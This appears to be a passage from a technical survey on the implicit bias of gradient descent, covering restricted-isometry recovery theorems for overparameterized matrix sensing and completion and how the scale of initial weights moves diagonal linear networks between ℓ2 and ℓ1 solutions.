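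The average squared measurement then gives the squared size of $X$ to within a fraction $\delta$. Random matrices with independent Gaussian entries have this property with high probability once $m$ is of order $dr/\delta^2$. The restriction to low rank is essential because symmetric $d \times d$ matrices have $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, so with fewer measurements than that, there is some nonzero symmetric matrix for which every measurement is zero.

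RIP concerns sizes, while gradients depend on inner products. To get from one to the other, take $X$ and $Y$ of Frobenius norm 1 whose ranks add up to at most $r$. Then $X+Y$ and $X-Y$ also have rank at most $r$, and

$$\frac1m\sum_i \langle A_i, X\rangle\langle A_i, Y\rangle = \frac1{4m}\sum_i\left(\langle A_i, X+Y\rangle^2 - \langle A_i, X-Y\rangle^2\right).$$

Applying the upper bound to one square and the lower bound to the other shows that the left side differs from $\langle X, Y\rangle$ by at most $\delta$. The matrix $\mathcal M(Q) = \frac1m\sum_i\langle A_i,Q\rangle A_i$ therefore acts like $Q$ when $Q$ has low rank. With the loss $\frac1{4m}\sum_i(\langle A_i,UU^\top\rangle - y_i)^2$, a step of gradient descent is

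$$U_{t+1} = U_t - \eta\,\mathcal M(U_tU_t^\top - W^*)\,U_t .$$

If every entry of $W^*$ were known, $\mathcal M$ would drop out of this formula. Under RIP, the formulas with and without $\mathcal M$ nearly agree as long as $U_tU_t^\top - W^*$ is close to low rank. When the rank of $Q$ is unrestricted, the spectral norm of $\mathcal M(Q) - Q$ can be as large as $\delta\|Q\|_*$, so many small eigenvalues can add up to a large error. The recovery proofs therefore have to show together that the product stays close to low rank and that the gradient stays accurate, since each holds only while the other does.

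### The theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang

The main result for a full-size factor comes from Li, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*. They scale $W^*$ to have largest eigenvalue 1 and write $\kappa$ for its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one. The factor $U$ has $d$ columns and starts at $\alpha B$, where $B$ is any orthonormal matrix, such as the identity. The theorem assumes $(4r,\delta)$-RIP with

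$$\delta \leq \frac{c}{\kappa^3\sqrt r\,\log^2 d},\qquad \alpha \leq c\min\{\delta\sqrt r\,\kappa,\ 1/d\},\qquad \eta\leq c\,\delta,$$

for a small constant $c$. Then, for every step number $T$ in the window

$$\frac{\kappa\log(d/\alpha)}{\eta} \;\lesssim\; T \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{d\kappa\alpha}},$$

the product satisfies

$$\|U_TU_T^\top - W^*\|_F^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\kappa^2},$$

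where $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The left side is the expected squared error on a new Gaussian measurement, so the theorem bounds the test error by the size of the start. The $d^2$ parameters of the model do not enter separately. For $d = 100$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-10}$, and with constants ignored, the squared error is at most $10^{-9}$ from step $28/\eta$ to step $10{,}000/\eta$.

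For Gaussian measurements, the condition on $\delta$ requires about $dr^2$ measurements, up to logarithms and a factor of $\kappa^6$. This scaling describes growth for large $d$ and does not give a useful count for small matrices. With $d=100$, $r=2$, $\kappa=1$ and $c=1$, it requires about 720,000 measurements, although 5,050 numbers determine a symmetric $100\times100$ matrix. In simulations, Li, Ma and Zhang used only $5dr$ measurements of a rank-5 matrix. With initialization $0.01I$, the test error was still falling after 100,000 steps.

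The guarantee holds only for a limited time because the unwanted part of $U$ keeps growing slowly, and the proof does not control it beyond that time. The nuclear norm conjecture is about the limit of infinite training time, which the theorem does not cover.

Without the factorization, RIP does not ensure that gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix. Suppose we take 2,500 Gaussian measurements of a rank-one symmetric $100\times100$ matrix $W^*$ of norm 1. Gradient descent directly on $W$ from zero converges to the projection of $W^*$ onto the span of the measurement matrices. That span fills about half of the 5,050-dimensional space of symmetric matrices, so the error is about 0.71, even if each gradient is accurate on low-rank matrices.

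In the factorized model, small directions grow in proportion to their size. The matrix $\mathcal M(W^*)$, which drives the early steps, is $W^*$ plus noise with eigenvalues up to about 0.3. If the product starts at scale $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the noisiest direction has grown only to about $\varepsilon^{0.7} = 0.00006$ when the true one reaches order one. Li, Ma and Zhang also tested descent on $W$ with a projection that removes negative eigenvalues after each step. It did much worse than the factorized model on rank-one targets, and worse still when $d$ rose from 100 to 150.

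### The rank-one proof

Let $W^* = zz^\top$ with $\|z\|_2 = 1$, and split the factor into a signal along $z$ and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$U_t = z\,a_t^\top + E_t,\qquad a_t = U_t^\top z .$$

Recovery means $\|a_t\| = 1$ and $E_t = 0$. If all entries were known, the two parts would follow

$$a_{t+1} = \left(1+\eta(1-\|a_t\|^2)\right)a_t - \eta E_t^\top E_t\,a_t,\qquad E_{t+1} = E_t - \eta E_t U_t^\top U_t .$$

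A small signal grows by a factor of about $1+\eta$ per step, and the remainder can only shrink. With few measurements, the proof splits $U_tU_t^\top - W^*$ into a part of rank at most 4 and the term $E_tE_t^\top$. RIP controls the low-rank part, and looser bounds are enough for $E_tE_t^\top$ because it is quadratic in a small quantity. In spectral norm, the remainder then satisfies

$$\|E_{t+1}\| \leq (1+2\eta\delta)\|E_t\| + 2\eta\delta\,\|a_t\| ,$$

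and the signal follows its full-data equation up to an error of similar form. The rest of the argument is an induction in two stages.

1. While $\|a_t\| \leq \frac12$, the signal grows by at least $1+\eta/3$ per step, so this stage lasts on the order of $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$ steps. In that time the remainder's own growth turns its initial size $\alpha$ into about $\alpha^{1-O(\delta)}$, which is still tiny. The signal also leaks into the remainder at a rate of $2\eta\delta\|a_t\|$ per step. Because the signal grows geometrically, its sizes over the whole stage sum to at most about $3/(2\eta)$, which makes the total leak about $3\delta$. The full induction gives $\|E_t\| \leq 9\delta$.
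2. Another $\log(1/\delta)/\eta$ steps or so bring $\|a_t\|$ to within order $\delta$ of 1. The remainder reaches at most order $\delta\log(1/\delta)$, and so does the final error.

This bound improves with more measurements but not with a smaller start, because the leak puts a floor under the remainder.

### What a higher rank adds

With several eigenvalues, the weakest direction takes about $\kappa$ times as long to grow as the strongest. During that time, the strong directions are already at full size and leak into the remainder at every step. Li, Ma and Zhang remove the leak by letting the signal subspace move. They start with $S_0$, the column space of $W^*$, and update it with the same matrix that updates the factor:

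$$S_{t+1} = (I - \eta M_t)\,S_t,\qquad M_t = \mathcal M(U_tU_t^\top - W^*) .$$

The signal is now the part of $U_t$ inside $S_t$. Since $U_{t+1} = (I-\eta M_t)U_t$, a step carries the signal entirely into $S_{t+1}$, and the new remainder comes only from the old one. The term $2\eta\delta\|a_t\|$ disappears. The remainder starts at size $\alpha$ and grows per step by a factor of at most

$$1 + \eta\,O(\delta\sqrt r + \sin\theta_t),$$

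where $\theta_t$ is the angle between $S_t$ and the column space of $W^*$.

The proof shows that this angle stays of order $\delta\sqrt r$, and the remainder stays below $4\alpha$, for the $\kappa\log(d/\alpha)/\eta$ steps it takes to learn the weakest direction. The smallest singular value of the signal grows by a factor of at least $1+\eta/(8\kappa)$ per step until it reaches $1/(2\sqrt\kappa)$. After that, the squared error shrinks geometrically to a level determined by $\alpha$.

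The theorem requires such a small $\delta$ to keep the remainder from growing by more than a constant factor over that many steps. This means $\delta\sqrt r\,\kappa\log(d/\alpha)$ must be at most of order one, and controlling the drift of the subspace adds further powers of $\kappa$ and the logarithm to the condition.

### Quadratic activations

The same method covers a simple nonlinear network. If a network squares the output of each hidden unit and adds the squares, its prediction for an input $x$ is $\sum_j (u_j^\top x)^2 = \langle xx^\top, UU^\top\rangle$, where the $u_j$ are the columns of $U$. Training it on inputs $x_i$ is matrix sensing with measurement matrices $x_ix_i^\top$.

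These matrices violate RIP. For the rank-one matrix $X = x_1x_1^\top/\|x_1\|^2$, which has norm 1, the first measurement alone is $\|x_1\|^2 \approx d$, so the average squared measurement is at least about $d^2/m$. This is much larger than 1 when $m$ grows only in proportion to $d$. Li, Ma and Zhang therefore drop examples with very large outputs from the loss. They also rescale the weights after every step to cancel a multiple of the identity that appears in the average gradient. The rescaling assumes that the norm of the true weights is known. With about $dr^5\kappa^6$ Gaussian examples, up to logarithms, this variant reaches a generalization error of order $d\kappa\alpha$ with $d$ hidden units. They leave standard gradient descent on this network to future work.

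### Random starts and narrower factors

In the detailed version of the 2019 theorem, $\delta$ must shrink as $1/\log^2(d/\alpha)$, so for a fixed set of measurements the theorem does not allow arbitrarily small $\alpha$ or guarantee arbitrarily small error. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, removed this restriction. In terms of the $\kappa$ used here, they need $(2r+1,\delta)$-RIP with $\delta$ of order $1/(\kappa^2\sqrt r)$, regardless of $\alpha$. Their result also allows Gaussian initialization and a factor with any number of columns $k \geq r$.

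Their proof connects small initialization to spectral initialization, an established method that takes the $r$ leading eigenvectors of $\mathcal M(W^*) = \frac1m\sum_i y_iA_i$ as a first guess. Under RIP, those eigenvectors lie near the column space of $W^*$. Gradient descent from a small initialization finds the same eigenvectors, since its first steps are power iteration on $\mathcal M(W^*)$ with a correction of order $\alpha^3$. First the factor aligns with the leading eigenvectors, then its $r$-th singular value grows to the scale of the data, and finally the product converges to $W^*$. The length of the alignment phase depends on $\kappa$ and $d/k$ but not on $\alpha$. Wider factors shorten it, because a random initialization with more columns overlaps more with the target directions.

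The theorem also covers $k = r$. Earlier work had shown that under RIP the loss has no bad local minima, but that result did not rule out gradient descent spending exponentially long near saddle points.

For random initialization, however, the guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below roughly $(2\kappa\sqrt{d/k})^{-6\kappa}$. With $k = d$ and $\kappa = 10$, this bound is about $10^{-78}$. With an orthonormal initialization and $k = d$, $\alpha$ only has to be small compared with $1/d$ and a power of $1/\kappa$.

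For $k > r$, these theorems bound the error by a power of $\alpha$ but do not guarantee exact recovery. A surplus column of length $e$ changes the product by $e^2$ and the loss by order $e^4$, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction and the column shrinks very slowly. *On the Computational and Statistical Complexity of Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing* attributes the failure of older statistical analyses to the same flatness.

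### The whole sequence of ranks

In *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that, under RIP, gradient descent goes through the later phases that the theory of greedy low-rank learning had to assume. Let $Z_s$ be the best fit to the measurements among positive semidefinite matrices of rank at most $s$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, gradient descent passes arbitrarily close to $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and so on until it reaches $W^*$. Until it comes near $Z_s$, the iterate's singular values beyond the $s$-th stay negligible. If the factor has only $k < r$ columns, gradient descent converges to $Z_k$.

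The proof first shows that the path enters a neighbourhood of $Z_s$ while it is still nearly rank $s$. From there it behaves like descent on a factor with exactly $s$ columns. RIP guarantees that $Z_s$ is unique and that, close to it, gradient descent on this narrower problem moves reliably towards it. The $3\times3$ example in which the greedy algorithm missed the rank-one fit has no such guarantee. The measurements of a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 have squared norm 16 if the 1 is at the top left and 2 if it is at the bottom right, so no rescaling of the measurements can satisfy RIP with $\delta$ below $7/9$.

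Jin and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of $W^*$ are distinct and that $\delta \leq 10^{-12}\kappa_*^{-4.5}r^{-1}$, where $\kappa_*$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest gap between neighbouring ones. Estimating the squared Frobenius norm of even a single matrix to a relative precision of $10^{-12}$ would take about $10^{24}$ Gaussian measurements. The theorem establishes the order in which gradient descent learns the components of $W^*$, but its constants are too extreme for it to apply to any real problem.

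### Two different factors

Stacking the factors reduces a rectangular problem with $W = UV^\top$ to a symmetric one, but RIP does not carry over, because the stacked matrix contains the blocks $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$, which the measurements do not involve. These blocks must be controlled another way, and *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) uses the balance between the factors to do so.

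Gradient flow keeps the imbalance $U^\top U - V^\top V$ exactly constant, but gradient descent with finite steps does not. In the experiments of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, the imbalance stayed tiny and nearly constant when every entry was known. With partial measurements it rose, then levelled off, still small but orders of magnitude larger. A bound on its overall size is too crude for their proof, so they also show that it is much smaller in the directions outside the target. They prove recovery from a small Gaussian initialization at any width $k \geq r$, with a relative error of order $\alpha^{3/5}$. *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (2026) instead studies gradient descent with an explicit penalty for imbalance.

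The table compares the four theorems. The last column follows from their RIP conditions for Gaussian measurements and omits constants and logarithms.

| Theorem | Factors and start | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and Zhang | $UU^\top$ with $d$ columns, orthonormal | $\kappa^6 d r^2$ |
| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | $UU^\top$ with any $k\geq r$, random | $\kappa^4 d r^2$ |
| Jin and colleagues | $UU^\top$ with any $k$, random | $\kappa_*^9 d r^3$ |
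| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues | $UV^\top$ with any $k\geq r$, random | $\kappa^6(d_1+d_2)r^2$ |

A rank-$r$ matrix has on the order of $dr$ degrees of freedom, and nuclear norm minimization needs only about that many Gaussian measurements. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing* (2025) calls the $dr^2$ condition pervasive in work on factorized gradient descent, and describes it as an open problem whether some initialization makes descent converge with order $dr$ measurements. However, the subtitle of *Non-convex matrix sensing* (2024) refers to breaking the quadratic barrier. The wide-factor theorems in the table still all need at least $dr^2$ measurements.

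### Larger starts and low-rank starts

Two lines of work relax the requirement of a tiny initialization, and both limit the rank in another way. In *Gradient descent in matrix factorization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that gradient descent still learns the eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues first when the initialization scale stays constant as $d$ grows. In one experiment with $d = 4000$, the target had leading eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 and a tail from 0.3 down to 0. From a random initialization at scale 0.5, the error fell in steep drops separated by plateaus.

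Their factor has only as many columns as the rank they want to recover, though, and they assume that every entry of the target is known, so only one matrix fits the data exactly. Their bound on the convergence time also relies on an unproved assumption about how gradient descent escapes saddle points.

Eftekhari and Zygalakis (2021), in *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing*, varied both the rank and the norm of the initialization. They used a $30\times30$ target of rank 2 and 240 Gaussian measurements, about half as many as the target's 465 distinct entries. With $\|U_0\|_F = 10^{-3}$, low-rank and high-rank initializations did almost equally well. At norm 1, the low-rank initialization had a much smaller test error, and at norm 1,000 both failed.

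They also proved that gradient flow recovers $W^*$ exactly from an initialization of rank $p \geq r$ that is not close to zero. The result requires $m$ to be at least of order $pd\log d$, the initialization to be no larger than the target, and the initial error not to be too large. Gradient flow cannot raise the rank of the product above $p$, and with that many measurements $W^*$ is the only matrix of rank at most $p$ that fits them exactly. The initialization therefore limits the rank directly, whereas with a tiny full-rank initialization the limit has to come from the training dynamics.

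### Matrix completion violates the assumption

In matrix completion, RIP fails even for rank-one matrices unless every entry is observed. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has a positive Frobenius norm, but all its measurements are zero, which violates the inequality for every $\delta < 1$. None of the theorems above therefore applies to film ratings or to any of the completion experiments.

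Completion theorems assume incoherence instead, meaning that the eigenvectors of the target $W^*$ spread their weight over many rows. Let $V^*$ be the $d\times r$ matrix of these eigenvectors. Its rows have average squared length $r/d$, and $W^*$ is $\mu$-incoherent if no row's squared length exceeds $\mu r/d$. The all-ones matrix has $\mu = 1$, and a matrix with one nonzero entry has $\mu = d$. If a low-rank matrix is incoherent, randomly sampled entries give a good estimate of its size.

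But an incoherent target does not guarantee that the gradient descent iterates are incoherent. Many earlier algorithms used penalties or projections to keep the row norms of $U$ small. Proofs without them either required a known rank and an initialization near the solution, or covered only the rank-one case.

Ma and Fattahi (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion*, proved recovery for plain gradient descent from a small start at any width. They assume that the data reveal each entry independently with the same probability. The number of observed entries must be of order

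$$d\,r^9\,\kappa^6\mu^4\log^6(1/\alpha)\log^2 d ,$$

and the final error is then proportional to $\alpha$. Neither quantity depends on the number of columns in $U$.

Their proof uses a leave-one-out argument. For each row $l$, it compares the real run with an imagined one in which row and column $l$ are fully known. The imagined run does not depend on which entries of row $l$ the sample contains, so standard probability bounds show that its row $l$ stays short. If the real run stays close to the imagined one, its row $l$ is short too. The classical version of this argument works only near the solution, because farther away the singular values of the two runs can drift apart. Ma and Fattahi compare only the column spaces, and in the imagined run they use the small $r\times r$ matrix of strengths from the real one. This makes the imagined run depend slightly on the sample in row $l$, and controlling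 that dependence raises the power of $r$.

The bound is optimal in the dimension $d$ up to logarithms, but very weak in the rank $r$. For $r = 3$, the factor $r^9$ is 19,683, so the theorem requires more entries than the matrix contains unless $d$ is at least that large. The paper's experiments succeeded with $d = 100$ and $r = 3$. The factor $\log^6(1/\alpha)$ also means that a smaller initialization requires more data, a restriction that Stöger and Soltanolkotabi had removed for sensing. This restriction disappears only when the factor matrix has exactly $r$ columns. A year later, *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (2025) still cited this theorem as the guarantee for overparametrized completion.

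More recent work mostly still assumes RIP. *Convexity in Disguise* (2026) assumes it for matrices of rank $2r$, and its sensing guarantee is for training that starts from a spectral estimate close to the true matrix. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) studies noisy measurements, where a wide factor can also fit the noise. It cites a result that, under a related condition called Sign-RIP, training on the ℓ1 loss (the sum of absolute errors) from a small initialization can recover the true matrix even when some global minimizers of the loss overfit.

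### Why RIP cannot separate low norm from low rank

Li, Ma and Zhang present their theorem as a proof of the nuclear norm conjecture under RIP. In their setting, gradient descent gets close to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, but that matrix is also the fit with the lowest rank. If another matrix of rank at most $r$ fit the data, its difference from $W^*$ would have rank at most $2r$ and its measurements would all be zero, so RIP for rank $2r$ would force the difference to be zero. $W^*$ is therefore the only fit of rank at most $r$.

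Recht and colleagues showed that, for small enough $\delta$, $W^*$ also has the smallest nuclear norm among all fits. Any other fit differs from $W^*$ by a matrix whose measurements are all zero, and RIP prevents such a matrix from having most of its size in a few singular values. Adding it to $W^*$ creates many new small singular values, which raise the nuclear norm by more than the change can lower it elsewhere.

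A recovery theorem under RIP is equally consistent with a bias towards low rank and one towards small nuclear norm. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi therefore describe the bias as towards "low-rank or small nuclear norm". The counterexamples to the conjecture are all completion problems, where RIP fails and the lowest-rank and minimum-nuclear-norm solutions can differ.

Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, made the comparison directly. They studied mirror descent, the finite-step version of the mirror flow on positive semidefinite matrices. Started at $\alpha I$, it converges for any measurements that some positive semidefinite matrix fits exactly, and among all such fits it minimizes

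$$\sum_i \left(\log\tfrac1\alpha - 1\right)\lambda_i + \lambda_i\log\lambda_i ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the first term, a multiple of the nuclear norm, dominates. Mirror descent therefore has the property that the conjecture attributed to gradient descent, and it recovers $W^*$ under the same conditions as nuclear norm minimization. For RIP, this means a $\delta$ below a fixed constant that doesn't depend on $r$ or $\kappa$.

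In the simulations of Wu and Rebeschini, the two algorithms ended at nearly the same matrix when there were enough measurements for nuclear norm minimization to succeed. With fewer measurements, gradient descent on the factors reached a matrix with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues had found the same pattern in matrix completion. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) uses the completion counterexamples to argue that rank minimization is the more useful interpretation. The evidence for that interpretation comes entirely from problems with too little data for the recovery theorems to apply.

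## How the size of the starting weights decides which solution is found

Most of the results so far describe the limit in which the starting weights shrink to zero. Real training starts from weights of nonzero size, and no formula links that size to the endpoint for matrices whose measurements don't commute. For vectors, *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact function that gradient flow minimizes in a diagonal linear network for every starting size α.

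### A model with an exact answer

The model is a linear regression that predicts $\langle\beta, x\rangle$ for an input $x$, but training adjusts two vectors $u$ and $v$, with $\beta = u^2 - v^2$ and squares taken entry by entry. Each square is equivalent to a two-layer diagonal network whose layers start with equal magnitudes, because gradient flow keeps those magnitudes equal. The second vector lets the entries of $\beta$ take either sign. It also lets $\beta$ start at exactly zero with nonzero weights, so training doesn't start at a saddle it can never leave. All the weights start at $\alpha$.

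Take the loss $\tfrac12\|X\beta - y\|_2^2$ and let $r(t) = X\beta(t) - y$ be the current errors. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2\,u\circ X^\top r,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2\,v\circ X^\top r,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Every weight changes in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. With $\nu = -4\int r\,dt$, they are $u^2 = \alpha^2 e^{X^\top\nu}$ and $v^2 = \alpha^2 e^{-X^\top\nu}$, and subtracting them gives

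$$\beta = 2\alpha^2\sinh(X^\top\nu),\qquad \sinh(s) = \tfrac12(e^s - e^{-s}).$$

In ordinary least squares, gradient descent started at zero keeps β a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. Here β is such a sum with the hyperbolic sine applied to each entry.

The function being minimized comes from inverting this relation, which gives $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2) = (X^\top\nu)_i$. The left side is the derivative with respect to $\beta_i$ of

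$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

This function is convex. Suppose the flow ends at some $\hat\beta$ that fits the data, and let $\beta'$ be any other fit. Then

$$Q_\alpha(\beta') \geq Q_\alpha(\hat\beta) + \langle X^\top\nu,\ \beta'-\hat\beta\rangle = Q_\alpha(\hat\beta) + \langle \nu,\ X\beta' - X\hat\beta\rangle = Q_\alpha(\hat\beta),$$

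so gradient flow ends at the fit with the smallest $Q_\alpha$.

### From the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm

If α is large, every $\beta_i/\alpha^2$ is close to zero, where $q(z)\approx z^2/4$. Then $Q_\alpha(\beta)\approx\|\beta\|_2^2/4\alpha^2$, and the flow ends at the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. If α is small, the ratios are large, where $q(z)\approx|z|(\log|z| - 1)$. Dividing by $\log(1/\alpha^2)$, which doesn't affect which fit is smallest, leaves

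$$\|\beta\|_1 + \frac{1}{\log(1/\alpha^2)}\sum_i|\beta_i|\left(\log|\beta_i| - 1\right).$$

The second term vanishes as α goes to zero, so the limit is the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

A single observation, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, is enough to show the whole range of solutions. Gradient flow from starting weights of size $\alpha$ gives $\beta_1 = 2\alpha^2\sinh\nu$ and $\beta_2 = 2\alpha^2\sinh 2\nu$, where $\nu$ is chosen so that the observation holds.

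| Starting weights α | Endpoint $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit of large α | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.200 | 0.894 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 1.197 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 1.048 | 0.957 |
| 0.001 | (0.001, 0.9995) | 1.0005 | 0.9995 |
| limit of small α | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With large starting weights, a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the data. The argument of the hyperbolic sine stays near zero, where the curve is almost straight, so β is almost a weighted sum of rows, as in least squares. This is lazy training, which the next section explains. With small starting weights, the argument has to become large to fit the data, and there the hyperbolic sine grows almost exponentially. The second coordinate has twice the influence on the observation, so it grows as $\alpha^2e^{2\nu}$ while the first grows as $\alpha^2e^{\nu}$. When the second reaches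 1, the first is only about α.

Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient flow on the factorized model does not generally end at the zero-loss weights nearest to the start, although it does in least squares. The nearest zero-loss weights give the correct solution in the limits of small and large α, but not between them. In the example with α = 0.1, they give β of about (0.03, 0.99), whereas the flow ends at (0.10, 0.95). The nearest-weights solution also approaches the ℓ1 solution much faster as α shrinks.

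### How small the weights must be

Woodworth and colleagues give an exponentially small starting size α, of order $\exp(-d/(\epsilon\|\beta^*\|_1))$, that guarantees a solution whose ℓ1 norm is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum. Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\beta^*$ is the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. For $d = 1000$, $\|\beta^*\|_1 = \sqrt5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this starting size is about $10^{-1942}$, far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent. For the ℓ2 end, a polynomially large α is enough. They suggest that this asymmetry explains why earlier experiments on matrix factorization had trouble reaching the small-α limit.

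That guarantee covers the worst case, while Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, derived the rate for a given problem. Let $g$ be the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and assume it is unique. Any other fit adds weight on coordinates where $g$ is zero, and may reduce the weight on coordinates where $g$ is nonzero. Let ϱ be the largest possible reduction per unit of weight added. It is always below 1, since otherwise $g$ would not be the unique minimizer. With two factors, the distance from the endpoint to $g$ shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{2(1-\varrho)}$. Matt and Stöger also proved a matching lower bound, so the exponent can't be improved. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) had already proved a power law, but without determining the exponent.

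In the example above, adding 2 to $\beta_1$ allows $\beta_2$ to fall by 1, so $\varrho = \tfrac12$ and the error is proportional to α, as in the table. The error shrinks much more slowly with α when the two coordinates have nearly equal coefficients in the observation. If the observation is $\beta_1 + 1.1\beta_2 = 1.1$, the ℓ1 answer is still (0, 1), but $\varrho = 0.91$ and the error shrinks only as $\alpha^{0.18}$. At α = 0.001 the flow ends near (0.23, 0.79). Reducing the first coordinate to 0.01 requires starting weights of about $10^{-11}$.

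A third factor removes most of this difficulty. For $\beta = u^N - v^N$ with $N\geq3$, Woodworth and colleagues find

$$\beta_i = \alpha^N\left[(1-z_i)^{-\frac{N}{N-2}} - (1+z_i)^{-\frac{N}{N-2}}\right],$$

where $z$ is again a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. To reach a normal size from a tiny α, a coordinate must have $z_i$ very close to 1 or −1, where the formula blows up. Any coordinate that stays a fixed distance away from these values remains at a constant times $\alpha^N$. The limits for large and small α are the same ℓ2 and ℓ1 answers as before, but Matt and Stöger prove that the error now shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^N$ whatever the value of ϱ.

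For the observation $\beta_1 + 1.1\beta_2 = 1.1$, three factors starting at 0.01 give a first coordinate of about 0.001. Two factors starting at 0.001 have the same initial product, $10^{-6}$, but give 0.23. With three factors, a large ϱ still increases the error, but through the constant. The error approaches $1331\,\alpha^3$ in this example and $7.7\,\alpha^3$ for $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$. In Matt and Stöger's simulations, noisy data pushed ϱ very close to 1, so the two-factor model approached the ℓ1 solution slowly and the deeper models did better.

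### Recovering a sparse vector

Which end of the range predicts better depends on the problem. Woodworth and colleagues tested this on sparse regression, with Gaussian inputs and slightly noisy targets generated from a vector $\beta^*$ with $r$ nonzero entries, each equal to $1/\sqrt r$. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to predict well, while the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm needs on the order of $d$.

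The difference is large in practice. With $d = 1000$, five nonzero entries and 100 examples, the smallest-ℓ2 fit is close to the projection of $\beta^*$ onto 100 random directions. This projection keeps only about a tenth of the squared length of $\beta^*$, so the squared error is about 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The flow therefore has to start from small weights to predict well. *Compressive Sensing* makes the corresponding point for exact recovery. Deep diagonal networks with small starting weights also favour sparse solutions if the data satisfy the null space property, meaning that every sufficiently sparse vector is the unique smallest-ℓ1 fit to its own measurements.

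Woodworth and colleagues then found, for each number of examples, the largest α that kept the test error below 0.025. Near the smallest number of examples at which the ℓ1 fit succeeds, α had to be extremely small. With slightly more data, a much larger α was enough. Models with three or more factors needed close to the fewest examples possible, even with starting weights of reasonable size.

Smaller starting weights slow training. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) found that larger starting values reduced the loss faster in a test on six-layer diagonal networks. To limit the slowdown, Woodworth and colleagues recommend the largest α that still generalizes, which may be well above the values needed to approach the ℓ1 limit.

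### Starting weights of unequal size

So far every weight has started at the same value. Suppose instead that the weights for coordinate $i$ start at $\alpha s_i$, where the fixed numbers $s_i$ give the shape of the start. The function minimized is then

$$\sum_i \alpha^2s_i^2\; q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2s_i^2}\right).$$

For large α, $Q_\alpha$ becomes proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2/s_i^2$, so the solution depends strongly on the shape of the starting weights. With the constraint $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, equal starting weights lead to (0.4, 0.8), while making the first coordinate's weights three times as large as the second's leads to (1.38, 0.31). As α approaches zero, the shape stops mattering and the solution again approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, because $s_i$ adds only a constant to the logarithm that dominates $Q_\alpha$.

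This holds only if all the weights shrink at the same rate. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that different rates lead to a solution that minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm. For example, if the first coordinate starts at α and the second at $\alpha^3$, the logarithms differ by a factor of three, so the limit minimizes $|\beta_1| + 3|\beta_2|$. The flow ends at (2, 0), whose ordinary ℓ1 norm is twice the minimum, however small α is.

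*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for products of three or more separate weights, the shape of the starting weights affects the limit even when all weights shrink together. The paper compares each coordinate to a traveller. The distance from near zero to normal size depends on the starting direction of the coordinate's weights, and the speed is the strength of the coordinate's correlation with the errors. The coordinate with the shortest travel time becomes nonzero first. With two factors, different starting sizes change the distance by an amount that becomes negligible next to $\log(1/\alpha)$, but with more factors they multiply it by an amount that stays the same as α shrinks. The result is an ℓ1 norm with its own weight for each coordinate and each sign.

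In the model $\beta = u^3 - v^3$, the weights blow up after a time inversely proportional to their starting size, so tripling the first coordinate's starting weights divides its ℓ1 weight by three. For the observation $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, this moves the limit from (0, 1) to (2, 0), whereas with two factors the same change leaves the limit at (0, 1). Greater depth brings the flow close to its small-α limit at larger α, but also makes that limit depend on the relative sizes of the starting weights.

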